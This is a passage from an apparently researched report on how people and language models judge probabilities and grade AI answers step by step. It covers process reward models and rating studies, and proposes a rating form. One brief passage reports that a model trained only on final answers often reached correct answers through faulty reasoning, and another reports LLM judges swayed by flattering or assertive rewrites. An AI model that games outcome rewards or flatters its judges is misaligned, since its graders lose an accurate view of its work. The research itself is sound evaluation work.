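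People can give coherent answers without knowing the subject. In the larger data set, four people answered 50% to every question, and their answers were coherent but badly wrong. With the most severe weighting, larger groups sometimes did worse than smaller ones because they were more likely to include one of these four. A person who is certain of a wrong answer poses the same problem.

Weights also transfer poorly between topics. On the general-knowledge questions, a student's coherence on other topics was a poor guide to their accuracy on a given topic. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, likewise found that weighting helped less on questions they had not used to set the weights, whereas adjusting the estimates always improved accuracy. Coherence may still indicate general forecasting skill. Ho, Budescu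 and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire on the rules of probability, and people who scored higher on it were also more accurate in forecasting tournaments.

### Estimates from language models

Researchers have started to test the same methods on language models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by how much a bettor could win for certain. If a forecaster gives 60% to a component and 65% to the conjunction, a bettor can buy a $1 bet on the component from the forecaster for 60 cents, sell the forecaster a $1 bet on the conjunction for 65 cents, and keep the 5 cents whatever happens. When the researchers showed the model GPT-OSS-120B all the related events together, most of its incoherence disappeared. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, because the model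 gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions.

Judging the parts separately can make a model more or less accurate, depending on the model. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compares direct classifications with ones rebuilt from separate judgements about broad categories and finer labels. Rebuilding made one system, Laya, more accurate and another, Jev, less accurate. Even Laya's rebuilt probabilities remained far from its direct ones, despite the gain in accuracy.

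*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a procedure in which one AI agent splits a question into up to five subquestions, and other agents forecast these without knowing the main question. This may prevent an opinion about the main question from biasing all the subquestion forecasts in the same direction. The first agent then makes its own forecast after seeing the others, so it does not have to multiply them.

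The company FutureSearch found that more coherent forecasting agents tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across nine agents. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, needing an average adjustment of 0.96 points per question, and the least accurate was the least consistent, needing 2.04 points. The sample is small, and stronger models may simply be better at both.

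## Studies of raters who grade AI answers in parts

A person who grades an AI answer step by step judges its parts separately, much as the homeowner did when she estimated punctuality and cost. Graders usually mark each part right or wrong instead of giving it a probability, and they grade text that a model has already written, so researchers can check whether many of the marks are correct.

These studies rarely measure conjunction errors. A grader would make one by judging "every step is right" more probable than "step 4 is right", but graders using the usual forms never give both probabilities. On many forms, marking one step wrong automatically marks the whole solution wrong, so the error cannot occur. The studies report how often graders agree, how many mistakes they catch, or how well a model performs after training on their marks. These results can show whether grading in parts gives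 better marks, but not whether it does so by preventing conjunction errors.

### Steps, labels and reward models

Two projects on mathematics problems set the pattern for step-level grading. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used grade-school word problems, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder ones. In both, the model wrote each step on its own line, so nobody had to decide where a step began or ended.

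| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader sees besides the problem and the model's solution | A correct worked solution | The correct final answer |
| What the grader does | Points to the first major mistake, if there is one | Marks each step positive, neutral or negative |
| Where grading stops | At the first major mistake | At the first negative step |
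| Labels used for training | 9,856, on 1,560 solutions | About 800,000, on 75,000 solutions |
| Who may grade | People who graded at least 3 of 4 test solutions correctly (21 of 91 candidates) | People who matched the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions |

Both schemes grade a step on more than whether it is true. Uesato and colleagues count a step as a major mistake if it gives false information or if the right answer can't be reached without undoing it. Lightman and colleagues' graders marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and positive if it also moved the solution forward. They marked all other steps negative, including true ones that a person could not easily check. The guidelines in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects outside mathematics, are similar. A "good" step has to be checkable from common knowledge, a simple calculation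 or a quick reference, and a step that takes great effort to verify is "bad". Top marks on every step therefore mean that a grader could follow and approve the solution, which doesn't guarantee that it is right.

Stopping at the first mistake saves time and gives the probabilities used in the product rule. Suppose people grade 100 three-step solutions, and 20 go wrong at step one. Of the remaining 80, 20 go wrong at step two, and of the 60 still left, 15 go wrong at step three. The graders have approved 80%, 75% and 75% of the solutions they checked at each step. Multiplying these gives 45%, the share of solutions with no mistakes. The steps don't have to be independent, because people grade a step only when all the earlier ones are right.

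Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, which learns to predict the mark a person would give a new solution. They use it to pick the best of many solutions, or to reward another model during training. Lightman and colleagues' reward model estimates the probability that each step is right, and the solution's score is the product of those probabilities. An alternative is to use the lowest step score, as in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026).

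Scoring a solution by its lowest step score or by the product of its step scores can change which solution wins. A solution with five steps at 90% has a lowest score of 90% and a product of 59%. One with four steps at 99% and one at 70% has a lowest score of 70% and a product of 67%. The lowest score doesn't reflect how many other steps could fail. Lightman and colleagues tried both methods and got the best results from the product, with neutral steps counted as right.

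### The results of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues trained one version of a model to imitate worked solutions written by people, and another only on whether its final answer was right. The first got the final answer wrong on 22.3% of test problems and the second on 23.5%, but the second more often reached a right answer through faulty reasoning. When a problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, for example, it gave the correct answer of 12 after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". Among solutions with correct final answers, graders found a mistake in 11.4% of the first version's and 19.8% of the second's.

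Uesato and colleagues had reward models choose among 96 solutions to each problem, and training the reward model on human step labels gave only slightly better results than training it on final answers alone. With a reward model trained on step labels, 14.1% of final answers were wrong, and 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers contained a mistake. With one trained only on final answers, the figures were 14.8% and 4.4%. This second model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally.

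Lightman and colleagues had far more step labels, and found that training on them worked clearly better than training on final answers. Their reward model, trained on step labels, chose from up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues think the two projects' results are consistent, because in their own experiments a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of final-answer labels, and the advantage grew with the number of step labels.

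The two reward models in that comparison were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of label varied. Step labels gave better results at every data set size. Human labels would have cost too much at that scale, so the large reward model supplied the step labels.

### Labels without annotators

The models in both projects are several generations old, and later projects have largely replaced human step labels with automatic ones. *ScalePRM* (2025) gives cost as the reason, since 800,000 human labels covered only 12,000 problems. In its method, a model checks each step several times independently, and a program combines the verdicts into a label. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision* builds correct and faulty chains of reasoning from symbolic rules, so the rules determine each label. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable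 Rewards* (2026), other researchers have trained step checkers with formal verification tools and have applied step-level rewards to AI agents, where they have to estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome.

People still audit samples of the automatic labels. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), the researchers inspected 450 automatic labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. Reviewers may accept labels they would not have chosen themselves, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher.

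*PRO-Step* (2026) studies systems that search for documents before answering. The research team graded 50 of these runs and agreed with the labelling model on 84% of steps. A separate audit by a stronger model measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning, which were judged on whether they added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up 10% of that audit, but they are the closest to what a person has to judge when reading an argument.

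### A better-trained model and a better judgement

Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that a reward model learns more from labels that locate the mistake. On hard problems, most of a model's solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so the label "wrong" gives the reward model little to learn from. Marking the faulty step gives it much more information. This would be true even if people were no better at spotting mistakes step by step than after one reading of the whole solution, so the results aren't evidence that grading in steps makes people more accurate.

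Neither project had people rate whole solutions for comparison. A computer checked the final answers, and in Lightman and colleagues' controlled experiment a reward model also replaced the human graders. The results are therefore good evidence about training but provide almost no evidence about human accuracy.

Uesato and colleagues had two people grade some of the solutions. On problems that the model usually got wrong, the graders agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.915. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers had already dropped four of the 21 graders for disagreeing too often on the same problems. On solutions with a correct final answer, graders agreed 87% of the time about whether every step was right, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions were fine, so two people who approved nearly all of them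 at random would have agreed about 80% of the time.

Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong final answer usually comes from a clear mistake, whereas a mistake that doesn't change the answer can be subtle. On average, graders reported mistakes in 3.4% of the best model's solutions, but the two graders never both found a mistake in the same solution. For example, one grader marked a solution wrong because of a blank line before the final answer.

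Grading step by step therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on whether the whole is sound. It worked best when people could see from the final answer that something had gone wrong. Lightman and colleagues' graders were usually in that position too, because the researchers deliberately chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, and only about 14% of the solutions in the full data set reached the correct answer. Since the graders knew the right answer, they mostly had to find a mistake they already had reason to expect, whereas a person checking an AI's answer to her own question has no such warning.

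### Marking summaries clause by clause

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) directly compared rating whole answers with finer grading. Raters checked long summaries for faithfulness, meaning that the source document supports what the summary states. Krishna and colleagues first surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that only 44 used human raters. In 37 of those, people rated each summary as a whole, and only 12 papers reported how well the raters agreed.

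One study compared two ways of grading 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In the finer method, the researchers split each sentence at punctuation and conjunctions, because a typical sentence made several claims. This separates a conjunction into its components. Three raters marked each clause as supported or not, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. In the whole-answer method, three other raters gave each summary a single score, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. All the raters were freelancers with relevant professional experience.

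| Summaries | Spread between raters, whole summary | Spread between raters, clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Clause marking roughly halved the spread, which is the standard deviation of the raters' scores for the same summary on a 100-point scale. The reduction was smallest when the researchers stopped the summarising models from copying long phrases, perhaps because raters can easily check a clause that repeats the article word for word.

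Part of the gain comes from averaging over many clauses. If a rater slips at random on one clause in ten, her score for a 20-clause summary will vary by only about 7 points out of 100, because her slips partly cancel out. On a five-point scale, a one-point move changes the score by at least 20. Krishna and colleagues also used different people for the two methods, so the raters may explain some of the difference. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, which suggests that clause marking made the scores steadier without changing the verdicts.

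A steadier score lets someone comparing two systems detect a difference with fewer summaries. It doesn't show that the individual marks are right, since raters can agree on a mistake. A high score also doesn't mean that everything in a summary is true. A summary with 19 supported clauses out of 20 scores 95 even though it contains an error.

The difference matters when raters mark only some of the clauses to save time. Krishna and colleagues found that marking a random half of the clauses ranked summaries nearly the same as marking all of them (a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. On the biomedical articles, marking less than about a third of the clauses gave a larger spread than rating the whole summary. If a single clause in a summary is wrong, a rater who sees a random half will miss it half the time.

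To measure accuracy, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation, and left another 50 alone. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly. Since half the clauses were sound, they caught at least 86% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected at most 14% of the sound clauses. They took a median of about 41 seconds per clause, but nearly two minutes for each of the first few in a summary, while they were still learning the source. Highlighting the passages that seemed relevant sped up the first few clauses but made no clear difference to accuracy or total time. No matching test measured how many planted errors people catch when they rate a whole summary, so the experiment can't show that judging clauses separately catches more.

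Accuracy depended heavily on the raters. On a similar test, crowd workers recruited through Amazon judged 62% of clauses correctly, when guessing would give 50%, while freelancers with writing experience judged 90% correctly. Splitting an answer into clauses was not enough for raters who lacked the skill or patience to check them.

### Finding the faulty step

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 2025) had 125 undergraduates at two American universities check a model's reasoning. Each student saw ten solutions to grade-school word problems, with four to seven steps each, and judged whether each was correct. Students who thought a solution was wrong had to name the faulty step.

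One group read the steps as ordinary text. The other three used interactive pages that put the problem beside the solution, summarised the key facts and gave each quantity its own colour. The pages showed the reasoning as text that appeared one step at a time, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram that linked each calculation to the next.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
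|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats gave significantly more correct verdicts than ordinary text, and did not differ significantly from one another. The differences in time between pairs of formats could be chance. (Zhou and colleagues print the same test statistic, 13.12, for verdicts, faulty steps and time, so at least two of the three are probably misprints. The separate comparisons between formats do not have this problem.)

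The verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. The interactive formats may have made students better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, or just more suspicious. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment can barely measure how often students reject correct solutions. Finding the faulty step is a better test, because a suspicious student still has to work out which of the four to seven steps is wrong.

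Every group saw the solution in steps, judged the whole and looked for the mistake, so the experiment also does not compare step-level grading with whole-answer rating. The formats differed in several features at once, so the gain from showing one step at a time might come from the colours or the summary. The length of the explanations, which can affect how readily people accept an answer, varied little. The result does support the modest conclusion that people locate mistakes more often when a page makes it easy to see which figures a step depends on.

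The table below sets the three studies side by side. A dash means that the study gives no usable figure.

| Task | Agreement between raters | Errors caught | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mistake, problems the model usually got wrong (Uesato and colleagues) | 92%, kappa 0.915 | – | – | – |
| Is every step right, when the final answer is correct? (Uesato and colleagues) | 87%, kappa 0.34 | – | – | – |
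| Whole-summary rating (Krishna and colleagues) | Spread of 14.0 points | – | – | – |
| Clause marking (Krishna and colleagues) | Spread of 7.8 points | At least 86% | At most 14% | 41 seconds per clause |
| Checking a solution as ordinary text (Zhou and colleagues) | – | Faulty step found 66% of the time | – | 65 seconds per solution |
| Checking a solution as a diagram (Zhou and colleagues) | – | Faulty step found 85% of the time | – | 58 seconds per solution |

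The comparison that would matter most for conjunction errors is missing. Two similar groups would rate the same answers, one judging each answer as a whole and the other judging its parts. Enough of the answers would be correct to measure false alarms as well as missed mistakes.

### Rubrics

A rubric divides a judgement by criterion, such as accuracy or clarity, rather than by step. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how well language models and decision models, which choose among fixed options, apply rubrics. The median score of three language models was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge, and it was significantly less accurate on two datasets. In one comparison, the median repeated 73 of the 84 confident errors made by a decision model called the Decider.

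These results show that judges can share errors, which averaging doesn't remove. The judges were machines, so the results can't show how accurately people grade with a rubric. But if human graders all find a fluent argument convincing, dividing the form into more separately scored parts may bring their scores closer together without making them more accurate.

### Conjunction errors in language models

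Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, so it matters whether these judges make conjunction errors. Recent models make fewer than people do. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions that 553 Americans had answered before the 2020 presidential election, such as how likely Biden was to win both Ohio and Missouri. People broke the conjunction rule in 58.5% of their judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8%. On 50 English items in *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five models never broke the rule, and the worst broke it 10% of the time. Both tests asked about the probability of events rather than the quality of an answer.

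Some of this success may come from familiarity with the puzzle. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that the decision model Jev chose correctly all 500 times on the original version of a problem like Linda's. On an edited version with the same logic, it chose wrongly all 500 times and gave the right answer a probability of less than 3%. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* that eight models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, and that accuracy fell by over 20% when they disguised well-known problems. A model's good record on the Linda problem is therefore weak evidence of how well it will judge a new chain of reasoning.

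Joint evaluation helps language models a little. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for the probabilities of a component and a conjunction, either in separate calls or together. In four model configurations, asking together lowered the conjunction relative to the component by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points. Jhang had decided in advance that only a change of at least 5 points would matter, and did not show that fewer answers broke the conjunction rule. In two of the configurations, the conjunction already averaged less than the component in separate calls, so there was little error to remove. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one had no confirmed effect on the conjunction. GPT-OSS-120B, which became much more coherent in the betting test when it saw related events together, seems to have had more to gain.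 A joint question also lets a model adjust its numbers to fit each other, so Jhang can't tell whether the models improved because they saw that one statement contains the other.

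## Building the remedies into a rating form

Psychologists tested the remedies for conjunction errors on problems like Linda's, while studies of graders looked mostly at agreement and at training models. Nobody seems to have combined the remedies in a form for rating AI answers, so the design below is a proposal. It is based partly on tests with AI answers and partly on analogy.

Suppose someone asks a language model how many 2.5-litre tins of paint she needs to give her bedroom walls two coats. The room is 5 metres by 4 metres and 2.5 metres high. The model answers in five steps:

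1. The walls are 18 metres round and 2.5 metres high, so they measure 45 square metres.
2. The door and window take up 5 square metres, which leaves 40.
3. Two coats will cover 80 square metres.
4. One litre covers 10 square metres, so you need 8 litres.
5. Each tin holds 2.5 litres, so you should buy four.

A rater who has to judge this answer would fill in the following form.

| Part of the form | What the rater does | Evidence that it helps |
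|---|---|---|
| Step grades | Gives the chance that each step is right, assuming that the earlier steps are | Direct for marking parts right or wrong, absent for giving them probabilities |
| Nested items | Gives the chance that "the final answer is right" and, beside it, that "the final answer and every step are right" | By analogy with laboratory problems |
| Count question | Answers "Of 100 answers like this, how many are right at every step?" | By analogy, and disputed |
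| Ways to fail | Writes down how the least certain step could be wrong | By analogy with medical judgement |
| Coherence check | Resolves any conflict that a program finds between her figures | By analogy with forecasts and quiz questions |

### Step grades

Grading each step separately has the best support. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions, a third written by doctors and the rest by the models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer as a whole and, at another time, rated up to six of its sentences individually. Agreement on medical correctness, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 for sentences. It was still 0.88 when an answer counted as correct only if the physician had accepted every sentence, the same kind of conjunction as "every step is right".

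These figures show agreement, and the physicians could have agreed on wrong ratings. Average correctness in the sentence ratings was between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, and this version of kappa is high whenever nearly all the ratings are the same. The doctors' answers scored 0.78 when rated whole and 0.99 when rated by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians who rated whole answers marked the doctors down for being brief. But the sentence ratings may also have missed faults that lie between sentences, such as two doses that conflict. Nobody had planted errors in the answers, so the study can't show which ratings were better.

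Raters agreed much less about relevance when they graded each sentence (about 0.3) than when they graded whole answers (0.71). Whether an answer addresses the question depends on all of it, so the form should have one relevance question for the whole answer and use the step grades only for correctness.

Neither the physicians nor the graders of mathematical solutions gave probabilities. The form needs them because a rater who can only tick "right" five times cannot record that she is less sure of step 4. It also needs the phrase "assuming the earlier steps are right", so that one mistake in measuring the walls does not lower every later grade. It is unclear whether raters can follow that instruction.

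### The nested items and the count

Four tins can be the right answer even if a step is wrong. If a litre covers only 9 square metres, step 4 is false and the job takes 8.9 litres, which still means four tins. The cases where the final answer and every step are right are therefore only some of the cases where the final answer is right.

Showing the two items side by side (joint evaluation) helped in the laboratory when people noticed that one set included the other. Raters could still make the error, as most people do on the plain Linda problem. To make the inclusion plainer, a designer could add a third item, "the final answer is right but at least one step is wrong". The figures for the two smaller sets should then add up to the figure for the larger one. The third item may not prevent the error, since many people still made it on the Scandinavian problem when given a similar option.

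A rater's answer to the count question depends on how they interpret "answers like this," and several interpretations are reasonable. One rater may think of 100 answers by the same model to household questions, and another of 100 answers that look as convincing as this one. A rater who has already found a mistake in step 2 may think of 100 answers with that mistake and write 0. A clearer version would be "Imagine 100 five-step answers that you have checked as carefully as this one and that seem as sound to you. In how many is the final answer right? In how many are the final answer and every step right?"

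The second version also supplies the larger group, which people lacked when separate groups of participants gave counts of feminist bank tellers. Laboratory results are mixed on whether asking for counts reduces errors further once people answer with numbers and have a clear reference group. A designer could therefore drop the count question more easily than any other part of the form.

### Ways a step could fail

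A rater who doubts step 4 could write that bare plaster soaks up more paint. In a report on intelligence analysis, the National Academies note that people readily find reasons for the explanation they favour but can produce contrary reasons if they have to. They cite a procedure of this kind that helped physicians make better use of what they knew. Listing the ways a step could fail should lower an overconfident grade.

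Asking for reasons would also lower a grade that was already right, so the form could ask for them only on the step with the lowest grade. A checklist might prompt better reasons than an empty box. Zhou and colleagues tested undergraduates with nine types of planted error, including wrong calculations, wrong units, values miscopied from the problem, invented facts and missing steps. No one has tested such a list as a prompt on a rating form.

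### When the figures conflict

Suppose the rater first puts the chance that every step in the answer is right at 85%. She then puts the chances for the individual steps at 95%, 90%, 95%, 80% and 95%, each time assuming that the earlier steps are right.

If 100 answers behaved as her grades imply, 95 would still be free of mistakes after step 1, about 86 after step 2, 81 after step 3, 65 after step 4 and 62 after step 5. By the product rule, her grades imply about a 62% chance that the whole answer is free of mistakes. Even if she were certain of every other step, that chance could not exceed the 80% she gave step 4, so her 85% for the whole answer is a conjunction error.

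She may have been thinking of the final answer when she wrote 85%. If so, her figures are consistent, and they imply that 23 of the 38 answers with a faulty step still give the right number of tins. This is possible because rounding up to whole tins hides small mistakes. The form should therefore show her the two nested items and let her move the 85% to the one she meant.

If she did mean every step, a program could replace 85% with 62% without telling her. But if she had rated each step just four points too low, the right figure would be 77%.

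The program could instead change all six figures as little as possible until they agree, as Mandel and colleagues did with the analysts' estimates. The closest consistent set is about 99%, 95%, 99%, 85% and 99% for the steps and 79% for the whole. This makes the rater almost certain of three steps to preserve her first impression. Collins and colleagues point out that such adjustments are sure to improve accuracy when the rules linking the figures are linear, meaning they involve only sums and differences. The product rule is not linear, so the guarantee does not cover this case.

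It seems better to show the rater the conflict and let her resolve it. The message could read, "Your step grades imply that about 62 of 100 such answers are right at every step, but you wrote 85. Which figures would you change?" She might lower the 85% or decide she graded step 4 too harshly. The program should keep both the original and revised figures so that researchers can later check which were more accurate.

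Asking the overall question again after the parts would probably correct few errors. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, asked 96 people in April 2019 to forecast three decisions, such as whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants gave a direct forecast, answered two questions about the decision maker's chances of success, and then gave the direct forecast again. About 30% of the first forecasts conflicted with the answers about the parts, but 69% of people did not change their forecasts, and only 12.8% of the inconsistent judgements became consistent. When people did revise a forecast, it tended to become more accurate. The procedure did not point out conflicts, so a form that did might work better, but this is a guess.

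Gomez and colleagues also calculated forecasts from the answers about the parts, using four different rules. Three of the rules did better than the direct forecasts, but the fourth, which turned nearly every answer into 0% or 100%, did worse. None of the rules multiplied a chain of steps. Wright and colleagues, in the one study that did multiply the parts of compound events, found no gain in accuracy. So there is no good evidence yet that 62% is a better figure than 85%.

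The rating for the whole can also be lower than the step ratings imply. If the rater grades the steps as before but gives the whole only 30%, she may have noticed a problem that none of the steps contains. The form should then offer her a box to describe it.

The check also needs to tolerate small mismatches. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues collected undergraduates' estimates for simple and compound weather events, and no student's estimates were coherent. If every mismatch triggers a warning, raters will learn to ignore the warnings. A threshold of 10 percentage points would flag the 85% but not a 65%, though any threshold would need testing.

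Passing the check is only weak evidence of a good rating. Zhu and colleagues found that more coherent poker players also judged probabilities more accurately, but those players had not seen a message telling them how to make their figures agree. Only the figures a rater gives before any warning can be good evidence of her skill.

### Which question comes first

The rater in the example gave her overall score first, which may have influenced her step grades. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators (2024)*, GPT-4 scored texts on several qualities in one response, starting with coherence and then consistency. The correlation between those two scores was 0.979, compared with 0.315 in human ratings, so GPT-4's first score apparently determined the next one. People may be less prone to this, but question order affects them too. *Annotation Sensitivity (2023)* cites a study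 in which raters labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when they judged hate speech and offensive language on one screen, and 33.8% in a version with a different order. The same paper notes that questions about opinions are more open to such effects than questions about facts, so an overall quality score is probably more vulnerable than a check on whether 18 × 2.5 is 45.

Starting with the steps also has a risk, because a rater who forms her overall judgement by averaging the five grades will write a figure near 91%. But an inflated overall figure does less harm at the end, where it can't influence the step grades and the coherence check will catch it. The form should therefore begin with the steps, then put the nested items on a new screen, then show any conflict.

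With this order, researchers don't get the rater's first impression of the whole answer, but they can collect first impressions from other raters. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation (2022)*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that collecting judgements in separate tasks makes the scores for different qualities less alike, but costs more.

### Choosing between two answers

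Many forms show two AI answers and have the rater pick the better one. Like joint evaluation, this puts two options side by side, but it can expose a conjunction error only when one answer contains the other, because the conjunction rule then determines which cannot be more probable. Suppose a second model answers the paint question in two steps and recommends three tins. Neither this answer nor the five-step one contains the other, so no rule of probability determines which is more likely to be right. A rater may choose the five-step answer only because its detail is convincing, which is the weakness that the Linda problem exposes, but her choice would not reveal this.

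One answer can contain another, as "Buy four tins, because you need 8 litres" contains "Buy four tins". The longer answer makes an additional claim, so it can't be more likely to be entirely correct. But a rater asked which answer is better can sensibly choose the longer one, because the reason is useful. To expose a conjunction error, the question would have to be which answer is more likely to be entirely correct.

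Studies that compare choosing with rating have looked at agreement and bias, not at conjunction errors. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected people's ratings of single answers on a seven-point scale and choices between pairs of the same answers. Across 500 pairs, the choices and ratings disagreed about 59% of the time. In 45% of all pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and the two methods picked opposite winners in only 14%. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since a fourth rater's choices matched those of the first three only 63% of the time.

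The way people judged answers still affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on choices and another on ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing between pairs, the system trained on choices improved its win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the system trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the system trained on choices gained 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings gained 5.

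Raters may agree somewhat more when they choose between items than when they rate each one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor (2026)*, five people judged images both ways. Agreement (kappa) was 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306 for choices inferred from their ratings. The difference is modest, and judging an image's beauty has little in common with checking an argument.

Side-by-side choices may also be easier to sway than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had language models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting reversed 35% of the verdicts when the models chose between two answers, and 9% when they scored each answer alone. In another test, where both answers followed the instructions equally well, judges that scored the answers separately gave them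 equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. Judges that compared them declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, and otherwise chose on style. Scores that seldom change may also miss real differences, though, and all the judges were language models, not people.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment (2026)* also used AI judges, in this case to review academic papers. Comparing papers in pairs ordered them about as well as scoring them did. Comparison seemed to work better at first, but that advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale, and it disappeared after an adjustment for how readily each method passed a paper.

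The form should have the rater judge the correctness of each answer separately. If she also has to choose between two answers, she can do so after grading both. *LMUnit (2024)* offers some support for this order. Raters who only chose between two responses barely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.04), while raters who first answered a set of test questions about the responses reached 0.52. The test questions drew everyone's attention to the same features, which would raise agreement even if the questions left out something important.

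### Mistakes that no step contains

The answer can be wrong even when every step is right. A model might write the five steps about paint correctly and then open its reply with the wrong answer, "You need three tins". Each step would deserve a high grade, and the product of the grades would not reflect the mismatch.

An answer can also be wrong because it leaves out a step. Suppose the customer had wanted to paint the ceiling too. The ceiling measures 20 square metres, so two coats add 40 and bring the total to 120 square metres. She would need 12 litres, or five tins. The five steps about the walls would all still be true, but the answer, four tins, would be too low.

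Raters find omissions hard to judge. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians agreed little on whether answers communicated the risks, with kappa between 0.24 and 0.43 across all versions. The researchers attribute this to raters having to think about what the answer should have contained. They suggest checklists of risks but did not test them. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among their nine error types, but each student saw only one error of each type, so only about 31 students judged missing steps in each format. The formats did not differ significantly on any single error type.

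The form can cover both problems with a sixth step, "Nothing necessary is missing, and the final answer follows from the steps". If the rater gives it 90%, the figure for a fully sound answer drops from 62% to 56%. To keep this step from becoming a formality, the form could ask her to list what any good answer would need to cover before she reads the answer. She would then notice the missing ceiling by comparing her list with the answer's steps. Nobody has tested this either.

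### Clicking through and cost

A tired rater can type 95% in all five boxes. The product is 77%, and if she enters a similar number for the whole, her answers pass the coherence check. Empty boxes are better than sliders that already show a value, but they don't stop her from typing the same number each time.

Researchers often use response times to detect such raters. Zhou and colleagues dropped four of their 129 students for averaging less than 20 seconds or more than 400 seconds per solution. Planting known errors is a more direct test. *Pearmut (2026)*, a tool for collecting human ratings of translations, lets researchers mix in attention checks that look like other items but have a known answer. On the paint form, a check could be an answer in which step 3 doubles 40 and gets 90. A rater who gives that step 95% is probably not reading it carefully.

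Grading in parts also takes longer. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians took an average of 460 seconds to grade an answer sentence by sentence and 239 seconds to grade it whole. At their pay of $25 an hour, grading 1,000 answers once each would cost about $3,200 by sentence and $1,660 as wholes. The physicians also found sentence grading harder, and it did not make them more confident.

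Bologna and colleagues recommend grading only three sentences per answer. This took about as long as rating the whole answer at once, and the scores correlated above 0.8 with scores from grading every sentence. It works for estimating an answer's average quality but, as with the half-marked summaries, not for checking whether every step is right. A safer way to save time is to let the rater stop at the first step she is sure is wrong, as the graders of mathematical solutions did.

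### A trial with known errors

To test the form, researchers would need answers whose faults they already know. They could prepare 40 five-step answers, 20 of them sound. Of the other 20, eight could have one false step and a wrong final answer, four a false step and a right final answer, four a missing step, and four a conclusion that does not follow. Some of the false steps should be mistakes that a model actually made, because planted ones may be easier to spot.

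Each rater would judge ten answers, five sound and five flawed, without knowing the proportion. Zhou and colleagues avoided a balanced set because they thought 18 solutions would tire their students. Not every rater needs to see every kind of mistake, so a random draw from the 40 avoids tiring them.

A factorial trial varies several features at once and assigns raters at random to every combination. This one would have three factors and 12 versions of the form:

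| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
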